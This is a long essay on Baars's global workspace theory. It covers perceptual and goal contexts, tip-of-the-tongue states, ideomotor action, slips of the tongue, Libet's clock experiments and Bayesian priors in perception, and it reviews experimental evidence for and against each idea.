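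Since 2016, critics of encapsulation have designed better experiments, but the results of each can plausibly be explained without cognitive penetration. Perhaps the answer matters less than both sides once thought. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 2023 that perception and thought differ because they use different kinds of representation. On his view, the distinction would remain even if thought sometimes influenced perception.

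### What Baars's theory needs

Baars's position is closer to Pylyshyn's than his emphasis on context might suggest. He says that perception is "relatively impervious to conceptual thought" and that we can't change what we see by thinking about it. He adds that concepts may influence which events people attend to and can call up mental images. Pylyshyn would have agreed with nearly all of this.

Most of Baars's perceptual contexts would survive if vision were fully encapsulated. The assumptions about lighting, walls and the motion of a boat are not beliefs, and a person can't give them up by learning that they are false. They still represent something, can be mistaken and unconsciously affect what she sees, so they count as contexts. Firestone and Scholl accept such influences, including influences from another sense. In one experiment they mention, a single flash of light seemed to flicker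 when people heard several beeps. Similarly, the passengers on the night flight see the cabin tilt because of signals from their organs of balance.

Contexts of this kind can also be learned. When an outline divides two areas, people tend to see the area with a familiar shape, such as a woman's profile, as the object and the other as background. In 1994, Mary Peterson and Bradley Gibson found that this preference disappeared when they turned the shape upside down, even if people knew what it was. The visual system had apparently become sensitive to the outline in its usual orientation.

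Even some effects that Firestone and Scholl explain away could be contexts in Baars's sense. An expectation that directs a person's attention to one corner of a cube would meet his definition, because it determines which cube she becomes conscious of. An expectation that brings a word to mind more easily would count too, and one that alters a judgement could be a conceptual context. But the backpack effect wouldn't count if people said the hill was steep only because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, since the backpack would then have changed what they reported and not what they experienced.

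Encapsulation would be a problem for Baars's view that goals, concepts and perceptual assumptions all act together on a single experience. The student in the library could still notice the right shelf because she wants to finish her degree, and be disappointed if the book she expected was not there. But her ambition and her knowledge of libraries could not change the shape or colour the shelf appears to have. The dominant context hierarchy would then be less unified than it appears in Baars's diagrams, because some contexts could affect only certain parts of an experience.

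The Ames room also challenges Baars's more basic claim that, given enough time and learning, any source of knowledge can help to resolve any ambiguity, and that the global workspace makes this possible. The observer consciously knows that the walls are crooked, so the workspace should be broadcasting this. The visual system needs exactly that information, but it continues to treat the walls as rectangular. Baars can reply that broadcasting helps only processors that can use the message. That is reasonable, but he would then need to say in advance which processors can use which messages, since otherwise he could explain any failure in the same way.

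## Goal contexts, intentions and voluntary action

Someone who knows that the walls of the Ames room are crooked can't make them look crooked, but she can decide to throw a ball at one. Baars explains such decisions with goal contexts, his term for intentions. His argument starts from what happens when people can't remember a word.

### A word on the tip of the tongue

Baars asks his readers for two names for the ancient flying reptiles. Many people are sure they know one but can't produce it. If someone suggests "tyrannosaurus", they reject it immediately, and they recognise "pterodactyl" as soon as they hear it. In 1890, William James described this tip-of-the-tongue state as a gap in consciousness that is "intensely active".

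Baars argues that the tip-of-the-tongue state must represent the missing word, because otherwise people couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong. Brown and McNeill found good evidence for this in *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), when they read students the definitions of rare words. Students who felt a word was about to come to them often knew something about its sound. When they guessed the first letter, they were right 57 per cent of the time.

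According to Baars, the state of searching for a missing word has no sensory quality. Two missing words may sound quite different, yet searching for one doesn't sound different from searching for the other. James noticed that the intention to say something also lacks a sensory quality before one has found the words. Baars concludes that such an intention is "a goal context searching for a conscious content". It represents something, is active, and helps determine which word the person becomes conscious of.

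He also describes an intention as an expectation about oneself. Unlike an expectation of rain, it depends on the person herself to fulfil it. This would explain why people are surprised by their own slips of the tongue. It also fits a story from the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Lamar Roberts, who stimulated the motor cortex of a conscious patient. Her hand moved, and when they asked whether she was moving it, she answered, "No, doctor, you are moving my hand." The movement matched no intention of hers, but she also knew that a surgeon was probing her brain, so the story is weak evidence about how she could tell that she wasn't moving her hand herself.

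### Is the intention unconscious?

Baars admits that people can't search for a word and contemplate a picture at the same time. In 1982, Michael Ryan and colleagues asked people to watch for certain numerals in a string of digits after they had failed to find a word. People did worse if the word was on the tip of their tongue than if they didn't know it. This is awkward for Baars, because he treats interference with other conscious tasks as one sign of conscious processing. He replies that contexts can take up limited capacity too. If so, an experimenter can't use interference to tell whether something is a conscious content or a context.

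People in a tip-of-the-tongue state also report feelings. In *What Do We Know When We Forget?*, Koriat and Nussinson (2014) describe people feeling convinced that they know the word, sensing that it is about to come to them, and growing frustrated, especially when they have already recalled part of it. *Introduction and history of research on tip of the tongue states* defines the state as a conscious experience. Even James wrote that "the gap of one word does not feel like the gap of another". Brown and McNeill quote this sentence, but Baars's quotation from the same passage stops just before it.

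The tip-of-the-tongue feeling may be separate from the search for the word. Schwartz (2006), in *Tip-of-the-tongue states as metacognition*, argues that the tip-of-the-tongue state is a feeling about one's own memory, and that psychologists should distinguish it from a word being temporarily out of reach. Later experiments gave this distinction some support. When people had to remember four digits while answering general knowledge questions, they recalled as many answers as before but reported fewer tip-of-the-tongue states.

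Baars later moved away from his 1988 description. In *Putting the focus on the fringe* (1993), he treats the state as a fringe experience, like the feeling that three words share an associate before one can name the associate. Baars (1997) even lists "clear and immediate intentions" among the contents of consciousness.

An intention most plausibly has a conscious part and an unconscious part. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue feels that it is close, and she may remember the question she is trying to answer. But the feeling isn't detailed enough to explain how she rejects "tyrannosaurus" and accepts "pterodactyl". Something else must represent the word's sound and meaning, and this could be a context in Baars's sense. If so, it is misleading to say that intentions simply *are* contexts, as Baars did in 1988.

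### Goals within goals

People usually act on several intentions at once. Someone who speaks a sentence has to choose the words, put them in order and speak loudly enough. In Baars's example, she may also want to sound educated without sounding stuffy. These goals can all constrain the sentence together because they are compatible, and she is conscious of few of them while she speaks. Such goals form the part of the dominant context hierarchy that concerns what a person is trying to do. Baars and Franklin later identified these goal hierarchies with what other psychologists call executive functions.

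Baars uses the goal hierarchy to explain why some things matter more to people than others. Finding food serves the goal of eating, which serves the goal of staying alive. The order can change, since food matters less after a meal, but the highest goals are stable. Baars treats the self as a lasting context of this kind.

An unfinished goal may also keep bringing related thoughts to mind. In 1981, Klos and Singer tested this with college students who had long-running conflicts with their parents. The students took part in a simulated argument, for instance about borrowing the car keys, and then lay in a quiet room and reported their thoughts. They thought about the argument more often if it had ended without a resolution. Baars takes this as evidence that an unresolved problem sets up a goal context, but the argument could also have returned to mind because it was upsetting, without any goal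 of resolving it.

### Conscious problem, unconscious work, conscious answer

Baars thinks that most problem solving follows a cycle. A person becomes conscious of a problem, unconscious processors work on it within the limits set by a goal context, and she becomes conscious of the answer. If the processors can't finish the job, she becomes conscious of an obstacle or a smaller problem, and the cycle starts again. He illustrates this by multiplying 12 by 24:

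| Conscious problem | Unconscious work | Conscious result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 24 | looking for a way to divide the problem | "first multiply 24 by 2" |
| 2 × 24 | finding the answer | 48 |
| 10 × 24 | adding a zero | 240 |
| 48 + 240 | adding the numbers | 288 |

The goal of multiplying 12 by 24 has to stay active from the first row of the table to the last, or the person would have no reason to add 48 to 240. But she doesn't need to keep repeating the goal to herself. Baars expects a beginner to be conscious of more steps than the table shows, and an expert to be conscious of fewer.

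Baars offered the sum as an illustration and didn't record anyone doing it. There is older evidence that a goal can work this way. In 1905, Narziss Ach reported experiments in which people prepared for an operation, such as adding or subtracting, and then saw a pair of digits. The right answer usually came to mind without their thinking of the instruction again. The digits were the same in either case, so the earlier instruction must have determined which number they thought of. Ach relied on people's memories of their own thinking, and they might have forgotten a brief thought about the instruction.

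Baars finds the same cycle in daydreaming, remembering, reversals of the Necker cube and the creation of poems. This makes it less useful as evidence for his theory, because any theory on which people are unconscious of most mental processing implies that something unconscious happens between a question and its answer. His more specific claim is that a goal context limits what can come to mind in the meantime, and experiments like Ach's are better suited to testing that.

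### How an idea becomes an action

James described lying in bed on a freezing morning, telling himself that he had to get up but failing to do it. Then he would start to think about the day ahead, the idea of getting up would occur to him while he wasn't thinking about the cold, and he would find that he was already up. He concluded that the idea of an action leads directly to the action unless another idea prevents it. Baars adopts this ideomotor theory as his account of voluntary action.

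The theory must explain why the same movement can be voluntary at one time and involuntary at another. The Oxford clergyman William Spooner supposedly said "our queer old Dean" when he meant "our dear old Queen". If he had then repeated the phrase to amuse his audience, the sounds could have been the same, but only the repetition would have been voluntary.

Baars divides the theory into five hypotheses. Someone trying to answer his question about flying reptiles might think of "tyrannosaurus" first.

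1. A conscious goal image sets off the action. This is a brief representation of the outcome, such as the sound of the word in her head. It needs little detail, and the imagined taste of a sandwich may be enough to send someone to the kitchen.
2. Other systems can compete with the image. Those that know what a tyrannosaurus was can push the word out of the workspace before she says it.
3. The details of the action stay unconscious. Once she settles on "pterodactyl", she has no idea how she moves her tongue to say it.
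4. The moment of acting may be under conscious control. She can have the word ready and wait for a signal to speak.
5. If nothing competes with the image, the action follows by default. She doesn't also have to command herself to speak.

The third hypothesis is the easiest to accept. Most people think the muscles that bend their fingers are in the hand, but the main ones are in the forearm. Few English speakers could say how they make "ba" sound different from "pa", although they do it all day. The difference is mostly a short delay between opening the lips and vibrating the vocal cords. The fourth hypothesis is also fairly uncontroversial, at least for a prepared action, because people can say when they are going to move and then do it.

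The second and fifth together give Baars his definition of voluntary action. The workspace broadcasts a goal image to every system that could block it, so an image that lasts long enough to cause an action has been checked, even if the person didn't notice. A voluntary action is one whose conscious parts have been through this editing. In a slip, the action starts before the systems that would block the image can do so. It also follows that when a person argues with herself about what to do, the last image determines the action, because no other image displaces it.

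### Does the image cause the action?

The classic demonstration of the first hypothesis is the Chevreul pendulum, a small weight on a string. If someone holds the string as still as she can and imagines the weight swinging towards and away from her, it soon starts to swing that way, although she doesn't feel her hand move. If she then imagines it swinging from side to side, it changes direction.

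The pendulum magnifies very small movements. A pendulum 25 centimetres long completes a swing in about a second, so tiny pushes at that rate add up. In 2021, Cantergi and colleagues recorded people's movements during the illusion and found that success depended on the pendulum's length and how much people moved their fingers. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an image can produce movements a person doesn't notice making. It is weaker evidence that ordinary actions, such as walking to the kitchen, start in the same way, because they take much more than a slight push at the right moment.

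In 1998, Daniel Wegner and colleagues told people to keep a pendulum from swinging in a particular direction. They tended to move it in that direction, especially if they had to do something else at the same time. This fits Baars's account quite well, because people have to think of a movement to avoid it, and a distraction would weaken whatever normally keeps the thought from taking effect.

Experiments on learned action effects avoid some of the problems with the pendulum. In 2001, Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel had people press either of two keys, one of which always produced a high tone and the other a low one. Later, when people heard one of the tones and could press whichever key they liked, they tended to choose the key that had produced it. When the experimenters told them which key to press after each tone, they responded more slowly if the other key had produced that tone. Learning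 the effect of an action had evidently also created a link from the effect back to the action.

Later experiments confirm the link but limit what it can explain. In 2007, Arvid Herwig and colleagues found evidence of the link only in people who had chosen which keys to press during practice. Roland Pfister and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who had followed a signal learned the link too, but it affected them only when they could choose freely in the test. In 2020, Dan Sun and colleagues concluded that people learn such links automatically but don't automatically act on them. If this is right, the fifth hypothesis is too strong, because thinking of an effect may lead a person to act only when she is looking for something to do.

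People also heard the tone in these experiments, so the results don't show what an imagined tone would do. Wilfried Kunde found better evidence in 2001. People were quicker to press a key hard if this would make a loud tone than if it would make a quiet one, and the reverse was true for soft presses. The tone came only after the press, so people must have represented it in advance. But a person can anticipate a tone unconsciously, whereas Baars's hypothesis requires a *conscious* image.

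### Slips of the tongue in the laboratory

Baars and Michael Motley spent years getting people to make slips. In one method, people silently read pairs of words such as "dart board", "dark bowl" and "dot bone", without knowing which pair they would have to say aloud. If they then had to say "barn door" quickly, they sometimes said "darn bore". In another, they had to repeat a sentence either as they had heard it or with its two halves reversed. Uncertainty about the order could turn "She hit the ball and saw her husband" into "She hit her husband".

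Baars reports that people made fewer slips, and in some cases none, when the slip would break a rule. They were less likely to turn "dart board" into "bart doard" than "barn door" into "darn bore", because "bart doard" is nonsense. Slips that produced bad grammar, false statements or embarrassing remarks were also rarer. Baars thinks many different systems must have inspected the planned words and stopped the worst mistakes.

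Another explanation for the shortage of nonsense slips is that the sounds a person prepares to say may activate words that contain them. This would give extra support to "darn" and "bore" but none to "bart" and "doard". Real words would then slip out more often, even if nothing inspected them first.

In 1975, Baars, Motley and Donald MacKay reported a result that seemed to rule out feedback between sounds and words as the explanation. According to Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen's *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, people appeared to suppress nonsense slips if the list contained some real words, but not if it contained only nonsense. Feedback should work the same way with both lists, whereas an editor could be less strict when everything was nonsense.

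*The lexical bias effect is modulated by context*, a longer reply from the same group, criticises the method of the 1975 experiment. The group's own experiments confirmed that the list matters, but for a different reason, as people seemed to suppress *real* words when everything else was nonsense. The researchers concluded that feedback and editing both occur, and that people adjust what they count as a mistake to the situation. In *Relative contributions of feedback and editing in language production*, McMillan, Corley and colleagues (2005) found that people exchanged similar sounds more often than dissimilar ones, which is another sign of feedback.

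This is a mixed result for Baars. His account requires editing but not feedback, and given the evidence for feedback, he can't attribute every missing slip to editing. But if people set their standard by the kind of material they have been reading, that standard is a good candidate for a goal context, because few people reading nonsense aloud would consciously tell themselves to avoid real words.

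The best evidence that people detect a slip before they make it comes from an experiment by Motley, Carl Camden and Baars. They used word pairs that would produce a sexual remark if the speaker swapped the first sounds. The electrical conductivity of people's skin rose sharply on these trials, even when they said the words correctly, but not on neutral ones, so some process had apparently detected the remark they nearly made. Baars concedes that nobody knows whether the planned slip was conscious. The experiment therefore supports his claim that people edit speech before they say it, but not his more distinctive claim that they do so by checking conscious images broadcast by the workspace.

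Other slips seem to reveal what a person has on her mind. People were more likely to make the slip "bad goof" just after reading "terrible error". Men who expected an electric shock made more slips about shocks, and men tested by an attractive woman made more sexual slips. Baars, Cohen and Bower used hypnosis to make people angry and then asked them to complete sentences such as "I always lost at cards with him and wanted to ___ more often". Angry people chose phrases with a double meaning, such as "beat him", far more often than happy people did.

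These effects don't have to come from goals. A man who expects a shock presumably wants to avoid one, but the word could come to mind simply because he is thinking about shocks. Baars recognises this and suggests comparing a hungry person who walks to the refrigerator with a person who isn't hungry and watches someone else do it. Both would have food in mind, but only the hungry one should make more slips that express a wish to eat. This would be a good test, though Baars gives no results from one.

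### What practice takes away

Baars suggests that goal images become briefer as an action becomes routine, until they last long enough to trigger the action but too briefly for anything to correct it. This would explain why bad habits are hard to stop. He cites a 1979 experiment in which Ellen Langer and Lois Imber taught people to turn letters into a simple code. People were still conscious of the steps after coding two sentences, but not after six. They then did an unrelated task in which some were titled "Assistant" and others "Boss", though all did the same work.

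When they returned to the code, the Assistants who had practised most made four times as many errors as before and took 40 per cent longer. Assistants with less practice did as well as the Bosses. Langer and Imber argue that people who no longer knew how they did the task couldn't check their own competence, so the title "Assistant" undermined their confidence. This fits Baars's view that people lose the ability to inspect an action when they lose conscious access to it. However, the experimenters measured performance and not goal images, so the result can't show that the images had become briefer.

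### Libet's clock

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment that seems to contradict the first hypothesis. They asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while a spot circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, people said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. If the brain started to prepare the action about a third of a second before the person felt the urge, a conscious image can't have set it off.

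Baars answers that this can't be true of every action, because people often know what they are going to do seconds or hours beforehand. He is right, even about Libet's participants, who had consciously agreed to move at some point. But Baars also claims that a momentary image triggers the movement when it happens, and an earlier plan doesn't supply that image.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene gave a better reply by proposing another explanation of the readiness potential. Activity in the brain drifts up and down at random. If a person has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, she may move whenever the drift crosses a threshold. Researchers who line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them will find a steady rise beforehand, because they have selected the moments when the activity happened to be rising. On this view, the early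 part of the readiness potential isn't a decision. To test the idea, Schurger's team sometimes interrupted people with a click and asked them to move immediately. As the model predicted, the quickest responses tended to follow activity that had already drifted towards the threshold.

The explanation suits arbitrary movements, but there is evidence that other decisions differ. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose which of two charities would receive money. A readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to the outcome, but was largely absent when it did.

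The reported times are doubtful too. In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep shortly after people pressed a button, and found that delaying the beep made people report a later decision. People evidently work out the time of a decision partly from what happens afterwards. If so, we can't use the 200 milliseconds to establish exactly when people became conscious of the urge.

One later experiment also fits Baars's idea of a race between action and editing. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect the readiness potential as it developed and flash a stop signal on a screen. People could cancel the movement only if the signal came at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. Because the prompt was external, the experiment measures how late an objection can still stop a movement, but it doesn't show that people raise such objections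 themselves.

These findings greatly weaken Libet's objection, but they don't show that conscious images cause actions. A random drift that crosses a threshold is compatible with Baars's theory only if the crossing also brings an image into the workspace before the person moves, and nobody has shown that it does.

### The reasons people give

If intentions are mostly unconscious, people should be bad at reporting them. Baars finds support for this in a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The stockings were identical, but 40 per cent of people chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, people gave reasons such as the quality of the material. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

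The stocking study is good evidence that people don't always know what influences their choices, but poor evidence about intentions. The shoppers intended to pick the best pair, and they could have said so. The position of the stockings influenced their choice, but presumably nobody had the goal of choosing something on the right. Position would count as a context only if the shoppers represented it in a way that affected how the stockings seemed to them. Perhaps they did, for example by expecting each pair to be better than the last, but the study doesn't show this.

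Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking quite accurately if they describe what they are attending to at the time, and much less accurately if they have to explain it afterwards. A shopper explaining her choice between identical stockings is an extreme case, because any difference she mentions is imaginary. Baars accepts that people can report images and inner speech well. He suggests that an intention has to be turned into one of these forms before it can be reported, and that information is lost in the process.

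His second explanation is that a goal image may pass too quickly for the person to describe it. This is possible, but it makes the first hypothesis as hard to refute as his prediction about masked words. Without some other sign of these images, such as a brain response that reliably accompanies them, their absence from people's reports isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

### Goals that people don't know they have

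Some psychologists claim to have given people goals without the people knowing. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues had people search for a list of words in a grid of letters. For some of them, the list included words such as "win" and "achieve". These people found more words in later puzzles than the others did, although they didn't seem to realise that the first list had affected them. In Baars's terms, consciously reading those words would have activated a goal context that kept working after people stopped thinking about the words.

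The evidence for such effects is mixed. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported two attempts to repeat this kind of experiment and found no effect in either. But in 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 352 results from experiments that had used words to prime goals or actions, and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when people valued the goal. They found only a little bias towards publishing positive results, but tests for that bias can miss a good deal of it, especially if researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. The average may well be too high, and we can't use it to predict whether any particular experiment will replicate.

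Even a reliable effect might not come from a goal. The word "achieve" might only bring ideas of success to mind, as "bread" brings "butter" to mind. A goal should make people persist despite obstacles and stop influencing them once they reach it. Experiments that test for these signs are more relevant to Baars than those that only compare scores.

Primes that people never see would be a more direct challenge to Baars, since he holds that a goal context can guide an action only after a conscious event has recruited it. In 2008, Henk Aarts and colleagues flashed words about physical effort too briefly for people to notice, and followed some of them with visible positive words such as "good". When people later had to squeeze a handgrip, those who had received the two kinds of word together squeezed harder. But the experimenters had asked them to squeeze, so they already had a conscious reason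 to do it, and the hidden words affected how hard they squeezed. To refute Baars's first hypothesis, an experimenter would have to get people to begin an action that they had no conscious goal of performing.

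## Contexts compared with priors in Bayesian models of perception

The visual system's assumption that light comes from above is one of Baars's examples of a context. It is also a standard example of a prior, the probability that an observer in a Bayesian model gives a hypothesis before considering the current evidence. If contexts are simply priors, researchers can apply the well-developed mathematics of Bayesian models to Baars's theory, and much of the research on perception becomes evidence about contexts.

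### Unconscious inference

In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing depends on "unconscious inferences" from sensations to their probable causes. In one of his examples, a person closes her eyes, gently presses the outer corner of one, and sees a glow on the side nearer her nose. The pressure stimulates a part of the retina that light normally reaches only from that side, so her visual system infers that light is coming from there. She still sees the glow there even though she knows her finger caused it.

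Bayes' rule specifies how strongly the evidence supports such a conclusion:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the observer has considered the evidence. It depends on the prior and on the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing their product by the overall probability of the evidence makes the posteriors of all the competing hypotheses add up to 1.

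Suppose a woman looks at a picture of a grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. For simplicity, assume that light can come only from above or below and that her visual system treats bumps and dents as equally likely. The table gives the probability of each combination of shape and light direction before she looks, first with a prior of 0.9 for light from above and then with 0.6.

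| Shape and light | Prior of 0.9 | Prior of 0.6 | Bright at the top? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.45 | 0.30 | yes |
| Dent, light from above | 0.45 | 0.30 | no |
| Bump, light from below | 0.05 | 0.20 | no |
| Dent, light from below | 0.05 | 0.20 | yes |

Only two of the combinations fit the picture. With the stronger prior, the probability of a bump is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. With the weaker one, it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6. The picture and the prior odds on its shape are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the assumption about light.

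Baars also says that a context always leaves some uncertainty, which a conscious experience reduces. Before the woman looks at the picture, she has 1 bit of uncertainty about the shape. The picture removes about 0.53 bits under the stronger assumption about light, but only about 0.03 under the weaker one. A firm context can therefore make an experience more informative, because the shading reveals little about the shape to someone who has little idea where the light is.

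Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) showed in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* that training can alter this assumption. People judged the shapes of shaded objects and also felt them, and what they felt implied that the light came from a different direction than they had assumed. Afterwards, their judgements of shape had shifted to fit the new direction. The shift carried over to a different task, judging how light or dark surfaces were, which suggests that the training changed an assumption about light and not just people's responses to particular pictures. However, the experiment changed the assumed direction of the light, whereas the example changes only the odds of above against below.

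The assumption may be partly innate. In 1970, Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens raised in cages lit from below still interpreted shading as if the light came from above.

### Predictions and errors

Predictive processing is one proposal for how a brain could carry out the calculation in Bayes' rule. *New methods, old questions*, a review of research on unconscious perception, traces the proposal back to Helmholtz. As Rorot (2021) explains in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, higher levels of the brain predict the input to lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the errors. If a higher level's guess is a bump lit from above, it predicts a bright top. A dark top would produce an error, and the higher level would then have to revise its guess.

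The brain also has to estimate how reliable each signal is, which modellers call its precision. In fog, a prediction error about the outline of a distant car should count for less than on a clear day. Many predictive-processing theorists explain attention as a change in these estimates.

Predictive processing seems to make cognitive penetration likely, since beliefs could be among the higher levels that send predictions down. But people still see the glow beside the nose when they believe it isn't there, so a realistic model has to limit which beliefs reach which levels.

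### Why contexts look like priors

The woman looking at the disc is not aware of assuming anything about light, so her prior is unconscious, as a context must be. Experience can also change it, just as it changes the passenger's expectations on the boat. Seriès and Seitz treat learned visual expectations in general as priors, although they list how quickly priors change as an open question.

Priors can also be nested, like the contexts in Baars's hierarchy. If the woman is in a theatre, her visual system might give a higher probability to light from below, because footlights are common there. Her belief about the kind of place she is in then determines a prior about the light, which affects the shape she sees.

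Both ideas also explain why expectations matter most when the input is ambiguous. Suppose she touches the disc, and what she feels is 99 times as likely if it is a dent as if it is a bump. With the stronger prior, the odds on a bump were 9 to 1 and are now 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. Her assumption about light hasn't changed, but the new evidence outweighs it. The ping-pong balls in the Ames room may work in the same way.

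The illusion in the Ames room is harder for a Bayesian to explain before anyone throws a ball. Most people have seen a few crooked rooms, but nobody has seen an adult double in height while walking across the floor. A visual system that weighed both facts should see a crooked room from the start. The modeller can reply that vision works out the shape of the walls without using knowledge about people. This is plausible, but the modeller is adding an assumption to fit the result, as Baars does when he says the assumption about walls was dominant.

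### Priors without experience

Priors also affect processing that never becomes conscious. In some models, the body's normal temperature is a prior, and the body sweats or shivers to correct departures from it. A spam filter can use Bayes' rule, which requires a prior, and some researchers use the rule to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples. Baars counts a representation as a context only if it shapes a conscious experience, so not every prior is a context.

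A prior can also be conscious. For example, a doctor may remind herself that a disease is rare before she interprets a test result. The mathematics is the same whether or not she is thinking about the disease's rarity, so we can't use it to determine whether an expectation is an unconscious context.

### Competing and combining

Baars describes incompatible contexts as competing until one dominates. Bayes' rule instead combines all the information and leaves every possible hypothesis with some probability. If the disc has a 60 per cent probability of being a bump, it still has a 40 per cent probability of being a dent, but the woman sees either a bump or a dent rather than something in between.

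A Bayesian model therefore needs another rule to turn probabilities into an experience. If the visual system always chooses the likelier shape, she will see a bump every time. If it picks each shape in proportion to its probability, she will see a dent on four looks out of ten. Baars's claim that the workspace admits only one consistent content could supply part of this rule, but it doesn't determine which of the two methods the brain uses.

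Bayesian models can produce competition as well. Rorot describes how they explain binocular rivalry, in which perception alternates between two images, such as a face shown to one eye and a house shown to the other. A prior rules out two such objects occupying the same place, so only one is perceived at a time. The other eye's input is left unexplained, and the resulting error grows until perception switches.

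The theories differ more clearly when a compromise is possible. In 2014, Jason Fischer and David Whitney asked people to report the tilt of striped patches shown one after another. The reports were biased towards the tilt of earlier patches, an effect called serial dependence. If a patch tilted 30 degrees followed one tilted 20, a person might report 28. This fits a Bayesian view, because objects usually change little from one moment to the next, so the recent past is a reasonable prior. On this view, the bias should also be stronger when the current patch is harder to judge. Guido Marco Cicchini and colleagues found this in 2018 with oblique tilts, which people judge less precisely than vertical or horizontal ones.

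Baars could say that the first patch set up a context for the second, but his model gives no reason to expect 28 rather than 20 or 30, so a prior is the better description here. But a 2020 experiment by Sujin Kim and colleagues supports Baars's view that conscious events set up contexts. They used binocular rivalry to keep some tilts out of awareness, and found that a tilt people hadn't consciously seen did not attract their next judgement.

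Researchers disagree about whether serial dependence changes what people see. In 2017, Matthias Fritsche and colleagues concluded that an earlier tilt makes the next one look less similar, and that the attraction toward the earlier tilt arises later, when people decide what to report. Cicchini and colleagues argued in the same year that the attraction acts on perception itself. If Fritsche's team is right, the earlier patch could still be a context for the judgement, but the prior would not explain how the next patch looks.

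### Can a goal be a probability?

Goals are the hardest contexts to treat as priors, because wanting something is different from thinking it likely. Supporters of active inference, which extends predictive processing to action, still treat goals as priors, as Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*. In their models, a person's goals are observations, such as having eaten, to which she gives a high probability in advance. She assumes she will make these observations and infers which course of action would most probably lead to them.

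The models score each course of action partly by how much its expected results differ from the preferred ones. An action also scores better if it would make the situation clearer or teach the person something new. In a dark room, for example, she might turn on the light just to find out where she is.

This resembles Baars's description of an intention as an expectation about oneself. But a farmer in a drought can want rain while expecting the drought to continue. A model of the farmer has to distinguish the desire from the expectation, and active inference does so by specifying preferred observations separately from beliefs about what will happen. Both are written as probabilities, but they have different roles in the model. The reply therefore shows that a goal can be written as a probability, but not that goals and perceptual assumptions are the same kind of thing.

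### Priors across the mouse brain

Baars leaves open how much contexts affect a content before it reaches the workspace. One way to investigate this is to find where the brain represents a prior. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that gave mice the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to centre it. For 20 to 100 trials at a time, the pattern was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and then the odds reversed without warning.

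On some trials the contrast was zero, so the mice could see nothing, but they were still rewarded for choosing the correct side. The 139 mice were correct on 58.7 per cent of these trials. An ideal observer that worked out the odds from earlier trials, and chose each side as often as those odds suggested, would have scored 61.1 per cent. After the odds reversed, the mice took about twice as long as this observer to adjust. The side they expected had almost no effect on their choices when the pattern was easy to see, as one would predict for a prior.

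The researchers then tried to read the ideal observer's estimate of the odds from brain activity just before the pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, when they would have expected about 12 by chance. When they added images of the cortex and corrected more strictly for chance, the number was 58. These regions included areas that control movement, areas at the front of the brain involved in decisions, and even the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the cortex.

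This is good evidence that an expectation can be present in early stages of vision before there is anything to see. It fits Baars's suggestion that some contexts act before a content reaches the workspace, and it counts against the view that the brain uses expectations only when making a decision. But the mice couldn't report what they saw or expected. The prior changed their choices, but that doesn't show that it changed their experience or that they were unconscious of it. A brain region may also carry information about the prior without using it to interpret the pattern.

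Other expectations may be represented less widely in the brain. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, had mice distinguish high from low tones while one answer earned a larger reward than the other. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex reflected the expected reward, but the information that the auditory cortex carried about the tones did not depend on it. The tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the brain may treat an expectation about what will appear differently from one about which answer will earn a larger reward, as one would expect if goals and perceptual assumptions are distinct.

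### The predictive global workspace

Several researchers have tried to combine the workspace with Bayesian inference. In Dehaene and Changeux's version of the theory, a stimulus becomes conscious if it is strong enough and the person attends to it. Whyte and Smith (2020) point out in *The Predictive Global Neuronal Workspace* that this version doesn't specify how expectation affects the process, and they built a computer model that does.

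In Whyte and Smith's model, recognising a colour requires only a brief, low-level inference, but saying "I see a red square" requires combining several ideas and keeping track of them while speaking. They propose that a content becomes conscious when inference reaches a level that covers enough time to guide a report or a similar plan. Jakob Hohwy's version also offers a reason for settling on one content at a time. As Rorot explains it, the brain has to hold its best hypothesis about the world fixed in order to choose an action.

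Whyte and Smith's simulations reproduced the effects of attention and stimulus strength that Dehaene's group had described. They also reproduced a 2014 finding by Michael Pitts and colleagues that had been awkward for the theory. Researchers had treated the P3, a late electrical response in the brain, as a sign that a stimulus had become conscious, but Pitts's group found that it depended on whether the stimulus mattered for the person's task. Simulating known results shows that an explanation could work, but not that it is correct. Rorot reports that the model predicts that the size of the P3 should also depend on whether a stimulus matches what the person expects. Checking that prediction would be a better test of the model.

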